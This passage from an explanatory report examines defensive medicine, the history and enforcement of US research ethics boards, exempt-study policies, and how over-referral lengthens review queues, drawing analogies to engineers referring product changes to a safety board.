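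The similar reaction to dropped claims makes sense because most doctors don't pay malpractice damages themselves, but they do bear the lost time, anxiety and damage to their reputation. An engineer whom an internal inquiry blames for a harmful product would face much the same harms, even without a court case. If engineers react as these doctors did, one bad incident could lead the engineers closest to it to take on fewer risky projects and refer more of those they keep. Colleagues would then take on the avoided projects, as other emergency doctors do with patients.

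Carroll and colleagues could not establish the value of all the extra care, so they describe their results as consistent with defensive medicine but not definitive. An earlier study by Carlson and colleagues of 985 emergency doctors, 72 of whom had been named in claims, found no change in how intensively the doctors treated patients, according to Relias Media's *A Look at How ED Defendants Change Practice Habits After Litigation*. Carroll and colleagues note that they could observe treatment patient by patient, while the earlier researchers could not. Because accusations affect only about 3% of emergency doctors a year, the Florida estimate amounts to just 1% more emergency spending overall.

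### Patients who cannot sue

The strongest evidence comes from the US Military Health System, where the law lets some patients sue but not others. Active-duty personnel treated at a military hospital cannot sue over negligent care, but family members and retired personnel treated at the same hospital can. Everyone can sue if a civilian hospital treats them.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
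|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family members and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this arrangement in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* to estimate how much care doctors provide because of potential lawsuits. Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways, so the study compares the difference between them for active-duty patients with the difference for family members and retirees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that military hospitals spend 2% less than civilian ones on family members and 7% less on active-duty patients. Subtracting the ordinary 2% difference between the hospitals leaves 5% that could come from immunity.

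This reasoning fails if active-duty patients who use military hospitals are unusual, for instance because those with complicated problems go elsewhere. Frakes and Gruber therefore looked at what happened when base hospitals closed. A closure moved patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health, and only the active-duty patients gained a right to sue by moving. Their online appendix lists 15 closures during the study period, 2003 to 2013. For people living within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the chance of inpatient treatment at any military hospital by 23%. Afterwards, treatment of active-duty patients in the affected areas became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

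The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that, with either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. The difference in diagnostic testing was 22%. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lower spending, judging by deaths, unplanned readmissions and other signs of poor care. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive", and the estimate varies with the method. For conditions that patients could not easily postpone, immunity reduced the intensity of treatment by 1.6% to 4.3%. When the sample included children and people over 60, some versions gave reductions of 10% or more.

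A small increase in deaths could be hard to detect in this study because the patients were mostly young and healthy, and only 0.47% died within 90 days of admission. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, and doctors paid for each procedure may respond differently to the law. A military doctor who treats both soldiers and their families may develop one set of habits for everyone, in which case the effect would be larger than 5% in a hospital where nobody could sue.

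The study also measured care only after patients had entered hospital, so it offers little evidence about the decision to send them there, which is the step most like referral to a safety board. The fainting study covers that decision, but its design is weaker.

### Why 93% of doctors and 5% of spending can both be right

Almost every doctor can truthfully report practising defensive medicine even if it adds little to total spending. In an invented example, 93 of every 100 doctors practise defensively, but each does so for only one patient in 20. Fewer than 5% of patients then receive defensive care. If this care adds a tenth to the cost of treating each of them, total spending rises by less than 0.5%.

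Estimates of the actual cost of defensive medicine are low. Katz cites an estimate of $55 billion for 2008, or 2.8% of US health spending, but it depends on many assumptions. The same review gives an estimate that 2.9% of costs on hospital medical wards are for purely defensive care and another 10.1% are for care that is only partly defensive. The partly defensive care corresponds to the grey area that doctors describe in interviews, and removing the fear of lawsuits might change only some of those decisions.

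Defensive doctors mostly add services that cost little compared with surgery or a long hospital stay, so a 22% difference in testing can accompany a 5% difference in spending. The effects on tests and admissions are a better guide than spending to what might happen to a safety board's queue, because the board is more likely to run short of reviewers' time than of money. They suggest that defensive behaviour could noticeably increase the number of borderline cases sent to the board even if it barely affected the company's costs. The percentages depend on American courts and hospitals, so there is no reason to expect the same ones in a software company.

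Doctors also have some reason to think that defensive care reduces their risk of being sued. In one study that Katz cites, doctors with high hospital costs (an average of $39,379) faced a 0.3% annual risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for those with low costs ($19,725). The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap would make it hard to persuade a worried doctor that extra tests offer no protection.

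### How an AI warning changes the blame

Hospitals now use AI to mark suspicious scans, which leaves a record of each warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some were told nothing about AI, while others were given different accounts of what an AI system had found. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected what the radiologist missed. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, telling them how often the AI made errors softened this judgement.

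Rejecting AI advice also looks worse than following it when the advice is conventional. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults, and German doctors, about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the Americans rated a doctor who followed it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it 4.74. German doctors, whose expert opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany, also rated rejection lower. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, no group's ratings differed significantly between doctors who followed it and doctors who rejected it.

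These experiments measured how people assign blame, not whether doctors order more scans or ask more colleagues for help. The threshold model predicts that they would, because a recorded warning increases the blame for not referring a case, even if most warnings are false alarms. A company that automatically attached risk warnings to product changes could put its engineers under the same pressure to refer.

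The radiologist's working routine also affects blame. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had marked as abnormal. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already in view. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it once before seeing the warning and again afterwards. The second reading reduced blame even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. It takes up the radiologist's time but doesn't add a case to anyone else's queue.

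## What sends research studies to ethics boards

When a harmless study ends up in an IRB's queue, a rule of the institution is a likelier cause than a nervous researcher. Doctors who order needless scans are protecting themselves, but in research on people, the university or hospital often has more to lose than the researcher, because federal officials can stop all of its government-funded studies at once if they find serious faults in how it reviews them. Researchers mostly want less review. An official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told Melinda Young, a reporter for Relias Media, that investigators generally try to submit their studies under the lowest level of oversight, and that about 10% of those submitted as exempt don't qualify.

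### Two rounds of federal penalties

An institution that wants federal money for research on people signs an assurance, a promise to follow the federal rules. Until 2000, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), then part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), enforced these assurances. If OPRR suspended an institution's assurance, nearly all of its research that needed IRB approval had to stop.

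In June 1998, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned that "the effectiveness of IRBs is in jeopardy". Universities had set up these institutional review boards in the 1970s, when there was far less research to oversee, and their volunteer members could no longer keep up. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), the inspector general wanted better training, more flexible rules and more accountability. Two years after the warning, the inspector general's staff found little progress on most of these changes, but enforcement had increased sharply.

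In March 1999, OPRR suspended more than 1,000 studies at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals over violations of informed consent. In May it stopped all human research at Duke University Medical Center for four days. Within a year, OPRR and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had halted some or all clinical research at seven more centres. OPRR acted when it found many deficiencies in how an institution protected research subjects, for example in who sat on its boards, how they checked studies already under way, or how researchers obtained consent. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) replaced OPRR in June 2000.

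OHRP suspended Johns Hopkins University's assurance a year later, on 19 July 2001, under a different director, Greg Koski. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study there, had died on 2 June after inhaling a chemical called hexamethonium.

Popular accounts often merge the two rounds. In his 2023 review of the book *From Oversight to Overkill*, Scott Alexander dates the Hopkins death to 1998 and says Ellis shut down the university's research under pressure from Congress. *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a short online post, corrects the sequence. Roche died after the suspensions of 1999, so her death cannot explain them. They began after an official report on overloaded boards. By the time she died, institutions had already had two years to learn that weaknesses in their review systems could get their research suspended.

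The Hopkins study got too little review. OHRP (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the board had found the published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The board also didn't know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the investigators gave it to others before those symptoms had cleared up and before telling the board.

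The study was too risky for expedited review, so the full board should have discussed it at a meeting, but it never did. The Hopkins boards also didn't discuss most of their other new studies individually. The medical school's boards had no minutes yet for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP suspected that these boards had too much work and thought that two boards were too few for so much research. It also asked for practices that take more time, including a separate discussion and vote for each study that needs the full board. OHRP worried that the boards were encouraging investigators to keep consent forms short, because the short forms left out important information.

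### How institutions responded

In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Sarah Babb draws on interviews with more than fifty people in and around IRBs to trace how institutions responded to federal enforcement. Until the late 1990s, faculty volunteers ran most boards with the help of a single clerk. They took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. Then federal officials began punishing institutions for noncompliance without fully defining compliance. Because of this uncertainty, institutions adopted the most conservative reading of the rules and hired skilled staff to apply them. Babb calls this period the "era of hypercompliance". By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of IRB workers said their office had at least three full-time staff.

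Federal compliance checks make the conservative reading attractive. Officials cannot set ethical precedents, so they mainly examine procedure: whether a properly formed committee met, considered the required criteria and kept records. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their IRB, says inspectors in this period concentrated on small procedural lapses. The Hopkins letter lists serious failures as well as clerical ones. A university reading it could not tell which of the 31 numbered points had led to the suspension of Hopkins's research, so the simplest response was to address every point.

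Institutions also risk federal penalties for reviewing too little, but not for reviewing too much. OHRP (2009) lists starting non-exempt research without IRB approval as a violation. An institution that reviews an exempt study breaks no federal rule, and most of the burden falls on the researcher who waits. In the threshold model, the university faces a very large loss if it lets the wrong study through and a small burden for each extra study it reviews. Its threshold should therefore be very low, even lower than that of the engineer with no deadline. The university writes the submission rules, so its threshold applies rather than the researcher's.

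The regulations had not changed, but under this reading of them IRBs began to review unfunded projects and studies that met the criteria for exemption, many of them in the social sciences and humanities. In *Regulating Creativity*, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007) describe the effect at Northwestern University, where several of them had served on the IRB or worked in its office. Researchers feared for their own projects and for the university's entire federal funding, and responded with resentful compliance or avoidance.

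Review also spread to places that had no federal research money to lose. Bledsoe and colleagues found a school district in Tennessee that seemed to apply IRB obligations to kindergartners' science fair entries. They suggest that schools adopted the rules partly because they came ready-made from universities and carried academic prestige. Some of the growth in review therefore looks like imitation that would have happened without the threat of suspension.

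### What people on the boards say about federal agencies

In *The Ethics Police?*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members, mostly at institutions that receive a lot of NIH funding. Many knew that researchers saw them as powerful but did not feel powerful. They described themselves as "merely following the regulations" and answering to higher administrative agencies.

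These interviews can support the idea that federal agencies drive review, but they can't show whether board members act out of fear or obedience. A board member who believes the rules leave no choice will demand a review without feeling afraid. Board members also have a reason to present their decisions as forced, since this directs researchers' anger elsewhere. Bartling and Fischbacher's players escaped punishment by handing a decision to someone else, and a board member who blames federal agencies may escape some resentment in the same way.

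*Is the problem overregulation or one of overinterpretation by IRBs?*, an early-2000s article in the trade newsletter IRB Advisor, contains more direct testimony about fear. Bernard Schwetz, then OHRP's new director, said that researchers who complained about the regulations were very often complaining about overinterpretation, which was frequently driven by fear of litigation. He said that after the National Cancer Institute set up a central IRB for cancer studies nationwide, local boards could accept its decision but often reviewed the whole study again because their institution's lawyer told them to.

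Dale Hammerschmidt, a medical professor at the University of Minnesota, said that IRBs had been "running a little scared" because of the shutdowns. Another contributor said that sponsors passed reports of adverse events to investigators and expected them to forward everything to the IRB, although the regulations did not specify what the IRB should do next. This practice closely resembles defensive referral, because each person in the chain gets rid of an awkward document by sending it on.

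Others in the article disagreed. Steven Peckman of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought lawyers who insisted on local review were doing their jobs, since an institution might still be responsible if a study approved elsewhere went wrong. Hammerschmidt himself said the complaints he had seen were mostly about investigators who gave the IRB too little information, not about overinterpretation. Babb reports that lawsuits over IRBs are rare, which weakens Schwetz's explanation. The law behind the regulations doesn't let individuals sue for violations. Institutions may have feared lawsuits anyway, as doctors in low-risk states do, or Schwetz may have preferred to blame the courts for a fear that his own office had helped to create.

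### Exempt studies that stay in the queue

Exempt research is the clearest test of how far institutions go beyond the rules, because the category exists to keep low-risk studies out of ordinary review. No federal regulation specifies who must decide that a study is exempt. The federal government advises against letting researchers decide for themselves because they have a conflict of interest, but HHS accepts other ways of dealing with that problem. An institution could write a checklist of yes-or-no questions in which certain answers clearly establish that a study is exempt. The researcher could fill it in, file it and begin work without waiting for anyone to read it.

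Many universities don't let researchers decide for themselves whether their studies are exempt from ethics review. At the University of Virginia, researchers "cannot 'self-exempt' from IRB review". They apply to the IRB office, where an experienced staff member decides, and some types of exempt study also need a limited review by a board member. The university also exempts fewer kinds of study than the Common Rule does. It refuses exemption to any study that involves deception, whereas the Common Rule exempts some harmless experiments in which subjects agree beforehand to being misled. It also refuses exemption to studies that use dates of birth from protected student records.

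Under Wayne State University's *Exempt Research* policy, a designated IRB member must "concur" that a study is exempt before it can start. Researchers must submit a signed form and the full research plan, and cannot ask for the decision in person or by telephone. Nobody can grant an exemption after the work has begun. The University of California, San Diego's *Level of Review* describes exempt studies as "technically exempt" from IRB review, but the university still requires researchers to submit them for office review and registration. It also has no current plan to use two exempt categories that federal officials added in 2018 for the storage and reuse of identifiable data and samples.

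These studies get a much lighter review than a drug trial, but each one still takes staff time and makes the researcher wait for an answer. The universities are also doing what outside bodies encourage. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), which accredits institutions' systems for protecting research subjects, expects its members to have policies that keep researchers from making exemption decisions. A university that wants accreditation would find it hard to use the checklist that HHS allows, so a federal recommendation can become close to compulsory without any change in the law.

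A committee in Thailand shows an extreme version. Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues (2014), in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, examined every study submitted to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Tropical Medicine at Mahidol University between January 2010 and September 2013. The committee exempted none in those 45 months. It also sent every new clinical study to a full meeting. For 2012, Adams and colleagues compared the committee's caseload with that of AAHRPP-accredited institutions:

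| Type of review | Mahidol committee | Median for an IRB at an accredited institution |
|---|---|---|
| Full meeting | 96 | 136 |
| Expedited | 3 | 133 |
| Exempt | 0 | 8 |

The absence of exemptions doesn't by itself prove excessive caution, because research on tropical diseases may include few studies that would qualify. The committee is registered with OHRP, but the American suspensions are unlikely to explain its habits a decade later. A committee's own procedures can give it a heavy caseload even if nobody has threatened it.

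### One study at 68 hospitals

The strictness of ethics boards is hard to compare because each board receives different studies. A team led by Elaine Larson of Columbia University got a better comparison by accident when it sought approval for the same study at 68 hospitals. The study examined how the working conditions of intensive care nurses affected safety, using a survey of nurses, Medicare data on discharged patients and hospital records such as staffing ratios. The responses to the requests for approval differed so much that the team wrote a separate paper about them.

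Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that 14 hospitals treated the study as exempt and 12, or about 17%, sent it to the full board. Most of the rest gave it expedited review, which accounted for 61.8% of the total in Larson, Bratts and colleagues' *A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals* (2004). The time to approval also varied widely.

Larson's team thought that expedited review was correct under OHRP's criteria. If so, 12 hospitals gave the study too much review and 14 gave it too little. A general fear of penalties would make nearly all the mistakes ones of too much review, so the split looks more like confusion about the rules. Marjorie Speers, who then directed AAHRPP, took a similar view, telling Relias Media that such differences come partly from how boards interpret the regulations and partly from what they feel comfortable doing, and that better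 procedures could reduce them.

Larson, who sat on an IRB, worried that boards were becoming overcautious for fear of missing something. Both explanations could be true, since hospitals could differ in their fears as well as their interpretations. A board at a large research hospital that federal officials had recently inspected would have more reason to choose the full meeting than one that handled a few studies a year. Only nine of the hospitals were associated with academic health centres, so the results may be weak evidence about the universities where the pressure to comply was strongest.

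### Studies that received too little review

The strongest evidence against a simple story of over-referral comes from the VA. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* compared the level of review that 313 studies received with the level they should have received under OHRP's decision charts. The numbers of disagreements below are calculated from the percentages, so they are approximate.

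| Review the study received | Studies | Agreement with federal criteria | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | About 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | About 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

In the first row, only about three studies in 140 received more review than they needed. Of the 60 exempt studies, ten should have had IRB review, six of them expedited and four by the full board. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrongly exempted studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%. Even 9% would be a serious problem, because doing non-exempt research without approval is serious noncompliance. The auditors concluded that exempt studies need more scrutiny.

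This is good evidence that VA boards followed the federal criteria closely when they decided which studies needed the full committee, but it doesn't show that those studies were dangerous enough to need it. The rules require full-board review even for a harmless study if its type isn't on the expedited list, and the auditors would have counted that study as correctly sorted. The audit also could not capture studies that researchers abandoned because they expected a long review, or the time staff spent confirming that the other exempt studies were exempt. The VA, whose studies OPRR had suspended in 1999, may also sort its cases more carefully than other institutions.

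These errors give universities a reason beyond defensiveness to forbid researchers from exempting their own studies. Ten percent of the studies submitted as exempt in Philadelphia didn't qualify, and ten of the 60 VA studies were exempted when they should have been reviewed. Reviewers can find the few misfiled studies only by checking all the studies submitted as exempt, or a sample of them.

### How strong the causal case is

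The evidence that federal penalties increased the number of studies under review comes from testimony, timing and institutional policy. People who worked on IRBs say that the shutdowns frightened their institutions. The conservative interpretations and the new compliance offices appeared soon after federal officials began suspending research. Current university policies demand more review than the regulations do. Babb also makes a rough comparison between universities with a lot of federally sponsored research, especially in biomedicine, which invested rapidly in IRB offices, and liberal arts colleges, which invested modestly and had little such research to penalise.

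We would expect that pattern if institutions were responding to the threat of losing money, but the same universities also had the most research to review. According to Bledsoe and colleagues, the NIH budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Universities therefore had more medical studies to process as well as more money at stake. In the same years, many also gave their IRBs new work on privacy and conflicts of interest. An office that grew for these reasons might have tightened its rules even if OPRR had never suspended anyone.

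Research on IRBs has no natural experiment like the one in the military hospitals, where some patients could sue and others at the same hospital could not. Comparing suspended institutions with similar ones that were not suspended, as Carroll and colleagues did with accused doctors, would be difficult because the others were frightened too. If every university tightened its rules after Duke, the comparison would show little difference and wrongly suggest that the suspensions had no effect.

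The US government revised the Common Rule in 2018 and expanded the exempt categories from January 2019. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, found that the share of active VA studies classed as exempt rose from 6.1% in 2016 to 21.9% in 2024. Annual audits found no increase in research done without the required approval. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out other causes, but the share had been flat for three years before the change and rose steadily after it. At least in the VA, the wording of the rules seems to have strongly influenced how boards sorted studies, regardless of how they felt about penalties.

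Federal inspections have become too rare to explain much on their own. OHRP carries out only three or four routine inspections a year, according to *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), and it shares responsibility for the country's approximately 2,300 IRBs with the FDA, which averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. A university might still worry about a very unlikely penalty that could stop all its research. Its policies may also last because accreditors expect them and professional staff now apply them.

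Recent events could help show whether exempt studies stay in the queue because of fear of federal penalties or because of habit and accreditation. In spring 2025, the government dismissed OHRP's director and dissolved its advisory committee (Defino, 2025, *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP*). If fear is the cause, universities should gradually begin to let researchers use the checklist as the threat fades. If they keep their present rules for years, habit and accreditation are the better explanation.

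## How over-referral turns into delay

A staff member may need only half an hour to confirm that a study is exempt from ethics review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a little extra work like this can add weeks to the wait for every case, including the dangerous ones, if the reviewers are already busy.

### Why the wait grows faster than the caseload

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's capacity taken up by arriving cases. A safety board that can finish 10 cases a week and receives 8 has a utilisation of 80%.

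Even a board with spare capacity can develop a queue, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. Three teams may refer cases on the same Monday, or one hard case may occupy the reviewers for days. Reviewers can't use a quiet Thursday to get ahead on cases that nobody has referred yet. As utilisation rises, they have fewer quiet days to clear the backlog from busy ones.

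The simplest model has one reviewer who takes cases in order, with random arrivals and random review lengths. Its main result is

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where "time in the system" covers both the wait and the review itself. The formula follows from Little's law, which John Little proved for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit: the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays open. A board with 40 open cases and 10 arrivals a week therefore takes four weeks per case on average, even if nobody has recorded any dates.

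Let A be the arrivals per week, C the capacity per week and T the mean time in the system. By Little's law there are A × T open cases on average. In this model, a new case finds that many ahead of it, and each takes 1 ÷ C weeks. Adding the new case's own review gives

T = (A × T + 1) ÷ C

which rearranges to T = 1 ÷ (C − A). For a board that can review 10 cases a week:

| Arrivals per week | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Open cases on average |
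|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

Suppose a board can review an average of 10 cases a week, and the company wants it to review 8. If engineers who fear blame send 1.5 more, the board receives 19% more cases, but in a standard queueing model (M/M/1) the average time from referral to decision rises from half a week to two weeks. Another 0.4 cases a week raises it to ten weeks, because the board has almost no spare capacity left to clear a backlog.

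Most of this delay falls on people other than the referrer. At 9.5 arrivals a week, one more referral adds about 40 weeks of waiting in total, 2 for the case itself and 38 for other cases. At 8 arrivals a week, it adds 2.5 weeks, 2 of them for other cases. The burden of a review in the company's threshold therefore rises with the board's workload, so a change worth referring when the board has time to spare may not be worth referring when it is nearly full.

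Unlike the model, real boards often have several reviewers, who can keep the queue shorter by sharing it. Irregular arrivals lengthen the wait. In John Kingman's 1961 approximation, the wait before review is proportional to the average of two measures of variability, one for arrivals and one for review lengths. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If product launches bunch at the end of each quarter and raise the arrival measure to 3, the average becomes 2, and the wait at 9.5 arrivals a week doubles from 1.9 weeks to 3.8.

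The times in the table are also long-run averages, which a board so close to capacity can take years to reach. A short surge can create a backlog much sooner. Suppose that after a frightening incident the board receives 12 cases a week for five weeks, which leaves it 10 cases behind. It then catches up in about five weeks if arrivals fall to 8 a week, but needs about 20 weeks if they fall only to 9.5.

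### Monthly meetings and returned cases

A committee that meets once a month makes cases wait even when it has no backlog. Cases that arrive evenly through the month wait two weeks on average for the next meeting. Filing deadlines lengthen the wait. Radford University's *Meeting Dates & Deadlines* requires researchers to submit studies for the full board 15 days before a monthly meeting, and later submissions wait for the following month. Studies therefore wait between 15 and about 45 days for a meeting, or a month on average. At Mahidol University, where each panel also meets monthly, Adams and colleagues found that researchers whose studies needed a meeting waited about 30 days for a first reply. A calendar like Radford's would cause a wait that long even if researchers submitted few studies.

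Cases that reviewers send back for changes add to the board's workload again when they return. Suppose a board that can do 10 reviews a week receives 8 new cases a week, and 15% of its reviews end with the case coming back for another full review. The board then has 9.4 reviews a week to do (8 ÷ 0.85), and a case spends an average of two weeks with the board instead of half a week, not counting the time the team spends on changes. If 20% of reviews end that way, the board has 10 reviews a week to do and the queue keeps growing.

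Boards can easily overlook the work of handling investigators' replies to their questions and demands. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026) counts new studies, changes to existing studies, annual reviews and several other kinds of submission, but its monthly totals leave out these replies, which add another 600 to 700 items a month. Many replies probably take less time than a first review, so they slow the queue less than the same number of first reviews would.

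Researchers and reviewers both cause studies to be sent back for another review. Rodriguez, Larson and a colleague at Columbia University examined 33 studies that needed at least two full-board reviews before approval in 2019, along with 244 that went through faster. According to Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process*, most of the delay came from researchers not describing their studies adequately. Some consent forms could not be understood by people without medical training, and others were unclear about how long the study would last. But some reviewers raised problems in the second or third round that they had missed in the first, and their letters could be hard to understand. Rodriguez was an intern in the office that runs Columbia's ethics boards, which may have made it easier to see the researchers' faults than the reviewers'.

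### How long ethics boards take

The largest careful measurement of review times comes from the VA. Researchers sampled 277 studies from ten of its largest boards and took the dates from the boards' records. Approval took 112 days on average, and few of the boards came near the 60 days that an expert panel had recommended. When the researchers adjusted for the level of review, one board still took 56 days longer than the comparison board, and another took 45 days less.

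Among VA studies, expedited reviews were 44 days shorter on average than full-board reviews, but exempt studies took about as long as those that went to the full board, because a research and development committee also had to approve them. Excluding that committee's time, exempt reviews were 21 days shorter than full-board reviews. Sorting a case into a lighter category therefore saves little time if the case must still wait for another committee.

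Recent figures from other institutions show how much the wait depends on both the institution and the level of review. The table gives median days from submission to final decision. The last row comes from an analysis of all 103 new studies submitted at one urban VA medical centre over two years. The other rows come from Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) and the national medians that Indiana University takes from AAHRPP.

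| Institution and period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University medical campus, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Mount Sinai, third quarter of 2025 | 60 | 36 | not given |
| Accredited institutions, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| One VA medical centre, 2009–2011 | 131 | 85 | 82 |

Full-board review is slowest in every row, so sending a minimal-risk study to the full committee out of caution will usually delay it. The difference between the medians overstates this delay, because full-board studies are also riskier and more complicated. Some reviews also take much longer than the median. Half of Boston's expedited studies had a decision within 5 days, but one took 108. These figures cover only studies that got a decision, so they leave out any that researchers abandoned while waiting.

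A lighter level of review isn't always faster. When Larson's team sought approval for the same study at 68 hospitals, the wait ranged from 1 to 303 days. Relias Media reports that expedited review took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full-board review. Marjorie Speers of AAHRPP, who had seen this elsewhere, suggested that an institution may have only a couple of people doing expedited reviews, who become overloaded, and that a reviewer may be less confident deciding alone than in a meeting. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that expedited studies took a median of 15.5 working days before the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with 9.5 for ordinary ones. During the pandemic, expedited studies were faster, at 9.5 days compared with 11.

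The time a board takes can also have little to do with how much it changes. In one multi-site study, approval took between 52 and 798 days depending on the site, yet only 12% of the sites asked for any procedural or substantive change. Some of the others may have checked the study carefully and found nothing wrong, but that would not explain why one site took about 15 times as long as another.

None of this directly confirms the queueing formula, because the boards publish their waiting times but not their capacity, so an outsider can't work out their utilisation. At the University of Michigan (2026), the median time for expedited review on the behavioural science board rose from 18 days in fiscal 2024 to 33 in 2025. A small rise in submissions to a board working near capacity might cause such a jump, but so could the loss of one experienced staff member.

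Virginia Commonwealth University's *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026) reports that the monthly number of new exempt and expedited studies fell from 26 to 18 to 12 between January and March, while the median time fell from 43 days to 34.5 to 18. This fits the formula, but three months is a small sample, and a board that cleared a backlog of old studies in January would show the same pattern.

Better evidence that most of the time is spent waiting comes from *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*, which compares 28 COVID-19 studies from spring and summer 2020 with 443 ordinary studies from the same months of 2019. The ordinary studies spent a median of 50 days with the committees, and the COVID-19 studies spent 8. Since reviewers could decide on urgent studies in 8 days, ordinary ones probably didn't need 50 days of work. However, reviewers may have worked longer hours or reviewed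 less thoroughly during the emergency, and other studies may have waited longer to make room.

### Delays that begin outside the board

A shorter queue would not remove all of the delay. At the VA medical centre in the table, investigators' slow responses to requested changes accounted for 80% of the extreme delays. In the Dutch study, ordinary research took a median of 98 days from submission to approval, about twice as long as the committees had the studies. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that the average review in New South Wales in 2012 took 77 days, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers.

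Investigators can also take a long time to submit a study to the board. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality improvement study through the boards of 14 hospitals and other sites. Site investigators took an average of 45 days to submit it, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the regulations caused the late submissions. If so, the rules delayed the study without adding to the boards' queues.

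The two kinds of delay may make each other worse. A researcher who has waited two months for a first reply may have started another project by then and so answer the board's questions late. An office that records how long it holds each case would attribute the extra weeks to the researcher.

Long chains of approvals add delay. The managers of SAFER 2, a British clinical trial, wanted to add an attractive front cover to a questionnaire that an ethics committee had already approved, to increase returns. They needed agreement from a trial oversight group, the ethics committee, the sponsor and the research office of each local health organisation. According to *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain*, the paperwork took a senior researcher about three days, and some approvals were still outstanding after more than four months.

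### How delay leads people around the board

In the threshold model, delay is part of the burden of referring. If a slower board doubles that burden for an engineer facing a launch, that engineer's threshold for referring also doubles, from 1% to 2%. An engineer with no deadline keeps referring as before. A slow board could therefore miss riskier cases from busy teams while still receiving trivial ones from teams with time to spare. Nobody has tested this prediction on ethics boards, but researchers have described several ways people avoid a slow review.

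Some researchers change their studies to avoid review. Zach Warren, a doctoral student at Georgetown University, surveyed investigators whose studies the university's board had reviewed. In *Researcher promotes IRB efficiency rating system*, Warren reports that 23% said review had delayed their research and 6% said they had changed their design or topic to avoid it. About 38% described a good experience. Warren acknowledged that the sample was small. Warren also had a personal grievance, because the board had taken five months over an expedited review of Warren's own survey on creativity in Afghanistan, by which time the visa had almost expired. Because the survey of investigators covered only people with reviewed studies, it missed anyone who had avoided the board altogether.

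Spellecy and May, in *More Than Cheating*, cite surveys in which clinical researchers commonly admitted deceiving their boards, from leaving out information to lying. They also describe researchers who give misleading information to get a study classed as exempt, and "IRB shopping", or submitting a study to one board after another until one approves it. The reasons researchers give for breaking the rules include long reviews, unreasonable demands and confusion about what needs review. Someone who has lied to a board has a motive to blame it, so these answers don't establish how much of the cheating faster review would prevent.

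Some researchers lose projects because ethics review takes too long. In interviews for *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a hospital consultant recalled joining an international trial whose approval came when the trial was about to close, so the hospital withdrew. The head of a private research firm counted at least three recent cases in which possible foreign partners had backed out because of slow review. The research didn't happen, even though these researchers, unlike doctors who restrict their practice to avoid lawsuits, weren't trying to escape scrutiny.

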